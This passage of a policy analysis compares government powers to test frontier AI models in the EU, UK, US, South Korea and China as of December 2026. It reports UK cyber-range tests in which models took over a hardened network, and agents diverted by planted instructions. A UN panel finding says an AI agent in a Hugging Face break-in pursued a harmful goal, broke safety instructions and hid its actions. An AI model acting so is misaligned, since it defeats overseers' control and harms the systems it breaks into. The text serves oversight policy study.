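| Enforceable duties begin | August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First information request | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Fining proceedings open | 18 December 2023 | None announced by early December 2026 |
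| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None announced |
| Fine | 5 December 2025, €120 million | None announced |

Almost 26 months passed between the first request to X and the fine. At the same pace, a fine following the first requests under the AI Act would come in October 2028. The AI Office sent its first requests sooner than the DSA team did, but more than 100 days after those August requests, the Commission had not announced proceedings against any AI company. It opened proceedings against X 67 days after its first request.

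The comparison has limits. The platform that the Commission fined in 2025 was still recognisably the one it began investigating in 2023, but an AI company's leading model is unlikely to stay recognisably the same for that long. X's breaches concerned its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Officials could examine these without measuring dangerous capabilities or settling whether the law covers a test that went wrong. Christoph points out that the DSA team was also larger and had experience from competition cases.

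A DSA case can move much faster if the company concedes. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok committed to withdraw it from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. Binding commitments could also shorten a case under the AI Act.

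## How other governments get to test models

Outside the EU, most government testing of advanced models happens because the developer has agreed to it. Its usefulness depends on whether the state could require it if the developer refused, who runs the tests, whether they take place before release, and what the state can do about a bad result. Britain, the United States, South Korea and China differ on all four points.

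### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more models than most governments have, although it has no legal power to demand access to them. AISI says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years. Its access dates back to the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023, where OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments evaluate their models before release.

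In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, promised to put such agreements into law. According to Tech Monitor, Kyle thought the voluntary arrangements worked but that the leading developers needed a binding obligation. The planned bill would also have made the institute independent of its government department. Two years later the UK still had no such law. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out 37 bills for the new parliamentary session, contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

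After the summer's incidents changed the debate, the British government announced a package of security measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At about the same time, it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

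A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It also lists the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous model. The text of the EU's AI Act covers most of these gaps, but it is doubtful whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

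Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the UK government can't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he did so because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

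Reynolds's position is compatible with the October clause if ministers want the power to test a model that worries them, without a duty to test every model. The EU's power works roughly this way. Britain's fear of losing access to models is reasonable, since its market is smaller than the EU's, but the leading American companies still sell their models in the EU, where the Commission has been able to compel tests since August. If the Commission compels a test and the companies stay, the British objection will be much weaker.

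Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A company that now gives it access to an unreleased model might be less willing to do so if the results could lead to a ban.

### What British access produced in December 2026

The institute's latest results show how much a government can learn from testing models by agreement. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

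The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike earlier networks, it had no weakness planted for the model to find. It belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, with three separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research.

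*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which a model started with a computer on the network but no password. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The institute gave the models only this objective.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
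| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

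All twelve runs succeeded. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than 78 per cent. The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had seen none of this on its earlier networks.

It is less certain how far the result applies to real companies. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It also lacked cloud services, which most real organisations use, and one of Windows' stronger defences, which did not work well in the simulation.

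The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The mistake can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and failed every time. But the test shows less about how the models would get into a well-defended network than about what they could do once inside.

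The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released it. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, its level for the most dangerous skills, and the institute judged that its own test results supported the rating. The British government had no power to delay the launch on that ground. It could warn potential victims, which the National Cyber Security Centre did in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

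### The United States: testing by agreement

The US government's civilian body for testing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI has no power to demand access to a model. Since 2024, it and its predecessor have worked under agreements with developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run itself. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Any government with enough computers and staff could do the same, but it would have no access to the developer's training records or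 internal tests.

In June 2026 President Trump moved the centre of this work towards the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave officials 60 days to do two things:

- develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models";
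- design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

The 30-day period therefore ends when the model is released to selected partners, which may be well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also points out that the order assigns testing to the security establishment instead of the civilian office that had previously done it. NIST appears in the order only as the channel for consulting the Secretary of Commerce.

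This makes the American arrangement narrower than the EU's. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not be covered. The order also attaches no penalty to a bad result. A developer whose model is covered can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release.

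The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was therefore unclear in October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it banned companies from sharing models with other governments. Under such a ban, an American company could receive an access decision from the Commission and an instruction from its own government not to comply. Any such ban can't be absolute, though, since the British institute tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November.

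### Export controls and the argument about licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic probably withdrew the models instead of blocking only foreign users because an online service can't easily tell which users are foreign. It was able to restore the models on 1 July.

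OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" but thought it the best way to reach a wider release. RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

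Several critics conclude that the United States now has a licensing system under another name. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This is a persuasive description of the companies' position, because a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market for 19 days is unlikely to refuse a request for early access.

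Just Security argues that the administration could not have created compulsory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so. But this argument concerns the executive order, and the export controls rest on separate legislation. The government can therefore still threaten to use them against a company that declines to take part in the voluntary framework.

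NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the disclaimer in section 3(c) more seriously, reading it as a rejection of an approval system like the one for medicines. It adds that the classified benchmark would be a sound basis for a compulsory system if a later government wanted one.

Companies would in some ways be better off under an ordinary licensing system, where applicants know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't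 rely on it to contest a decision about its model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, and he also wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June intervention came without a published test that Anthropic or anyone else could check.

### Congress and the states

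A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the federal government the power to require testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill is about as strong as the EU's rules on access and much stricter on timing, because it would apply before release. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

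California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 but doesn't let the state test them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

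California's reporting rules cover some models that the European Commission probably couldn't test under Article 92. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These models may never reach the market, and the state learns only what the developer has concluded about them.

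New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Neither state can therefore stop a release because of test results, and neither can order a test.

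### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU, the country uses training compute to identify the most advanced AI, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a system must also meet other conditions. Developers of systems that qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

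If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents. It can also enter a company's offices and inspect records, which the Commission can't do with model providers. But the article doesn't expressly let officials run the model, and it gives them no right like the Commission's to the weights or to a version without safeguards. The country's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, can test models, but it would normally need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

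The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or roughly €20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is negligible for a company such as OpenAI. An order could still be effective because of the publicity, or because a company with Korean customers wants to stay on good terms with the ministry.

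### China

China is the only major country that routinely requires tests before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

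The provider does the first round of testing itself or hires somebody to do it. A technical document of 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, set out what the tests had to include:

| Test | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
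| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all sensitive questions. After the provider submits its results, local and national CAC officials review them and can ask the model their own questions. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help.

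The state has considerable leverage. A service can't lawfully launch until it gets through the process, and the authorities can suspend one that breaks the rules. Under Article 20 they can also have a foreign service blocked, which the Commission can't do with a model.

But China's tests mostly measure different things from the EU's. The 31 risks include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and inaccurate answers, but the list begins with political content, such as incitement to subvert state power. Such questions don't measure whether an agent can break into a network. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A separate Chinese governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI and biological and chemical weapons, but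 it isn't binding.

### The UN's scientific panel

People could easily confuse the EU's scientific panel with the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the UN panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Their reports should be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it, and they don't cover military AI.

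The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September 2026. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), loss of control requires an AI agent with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it do so, and all three were present in the incident. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

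The panel has no power to question a company or test a model, so it presumably had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had disclosed. It can explain that evidence but can't check whether the companies left anything out. The EU's panel can at least ask the AI Office to demand documents.

The UN panel has more freedom to speak publicly than the EU's panel, whose alerts can stay confidential. The UN doesn't review or approve its panel's findings, and the panel published a full assessment about two months after the break-in. The panel also found that the problem of governing AI is moving from models to agents. This is awkward for the EU because its strongest testing powers apply to models, although the AI Office has been able to investigate some AI systems since July.

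### Consent and compulsion

Testing by agreement can be very fast. The British institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November and published its results three weeks later. Under the AI Act, even the emergency procedure would probably take about four weeks, and an ordinary case almost eight months. Testing by agreement doesn't require an access decision, consultation of the AI Board or legally defensible reasons.

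Voluntary access is fast only if the company wants it to be, as ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 suggests. Britain had an established institute, a record of competent work and a relationship with the companies. A government without these can wait a long time and has no deadline to enforce. The Commission's power to evaluate models is most useful in this situation.

Whatever the legal basis, how quickly a government can test a model also depends on preparation. If the institute had begun to build the Zero Energy test network when OpenAI offered it the model, the results would have come out in spring 2027. A median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 per second, and the institute must have run several at once to finish twelve in four days. The AI Office would need similar test networks ready before it adopts an access decision, and the decision would have to guarantee that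 the model can process tokens fast enough to use them.

The best voluntary arrangements come close to the depth of access the Commission could demand. The British institute had access to an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, and METR worked from Anthropic's internal data. Voluntary access can also come earlier, because the Commission can compel access only to a model already on the EU market, while a company can share one it hasn't released. Earlier access is a large advantage when testers find dangers that the developer can fix before launch.

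A government that cannot compel a company to give it access must accept conditions like Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, or lose its access. The limits of this arrangement are easiest to miss when relations are good, because a tester may never learn about a model or records that the company chose not to mention. The Commission, by contrast, can ask for everything relevant and fine a company that leaves something out.

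It is harder to say which approach makes companies more candid. Engineers may talk more openly to researchers who can't punish their employer. A company that expects a fine will have lawyers check every answer, and its staff may write less down. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents didn't satisfy the AI Office. The answers to its formal requests are unpublished, so it isn't yet known whether compulsion produced better information.

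Compulsion can make the tester less open as well. No legal decision depended on the British institute's results, so it could admit that its router was misconfigured. If the AI Office had used the same runs to justify an order against OpenAI, the company's lawyers would have first challenged the order over that error. An enforcement authority therefore has to choose its methods more carefully and be more guarded about admitting mistakes.

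The difference is greatest when a test goes badly. Britain found that an OpenAI model could take over a hardened network without human help, and OpenAI released it anyway. The release wasn't necessarily wrong, since the public version had safeguards, but OpenAI alone made the decision. In the same position, the Commission could order better safeguards or keep the model off the market, if it was prepared to face the American reaction. The US government took two models off the market, but without a published standard or test result. Such a withdrawal protects the public only if officials happen to be right, and developers learn little about what to fix.

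Many arrangements fall between voluntary and compulsory. American companies agree to testing knowing that the government can use export controls. The Commission's powers may likewise have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5, though there is no proof of this. The EU would probably do best to seek early access by agreement, as Britain does, and use its powers when a company refuses, delays or holds something back. Companies have more reason to agree if they believe the Commission would otherwise compel them, but no case has yet shown that it would.

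The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| | Can it compel access? | Who tests? | Before release? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, but no known use | AI Office or appointed experts | Only by agreement | Orders, withdrawal, fines |
| United Kingdom | No; government has proposed a power | AI Security Institute | Yes, by agreement | Publication and warnings |
| United States, federal | Not formally | NSA and other agencies; CAISI | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, by agreement | Nothing in the order; export controls used in June |
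| California, and New York from 2027 | No | Developer | Developer must report its own assessment | No power to stop a release; fines for breaking the law's duties |
| South Korea | Documents and inspections | Mainly developer | No government test required | Orders to stop or correct; small fines |
| China | Yes | Provider, then CAC | Yes, for most public services | No launch, suspension or blocking |
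| UN panel | No | Nobody | No | Published findings |
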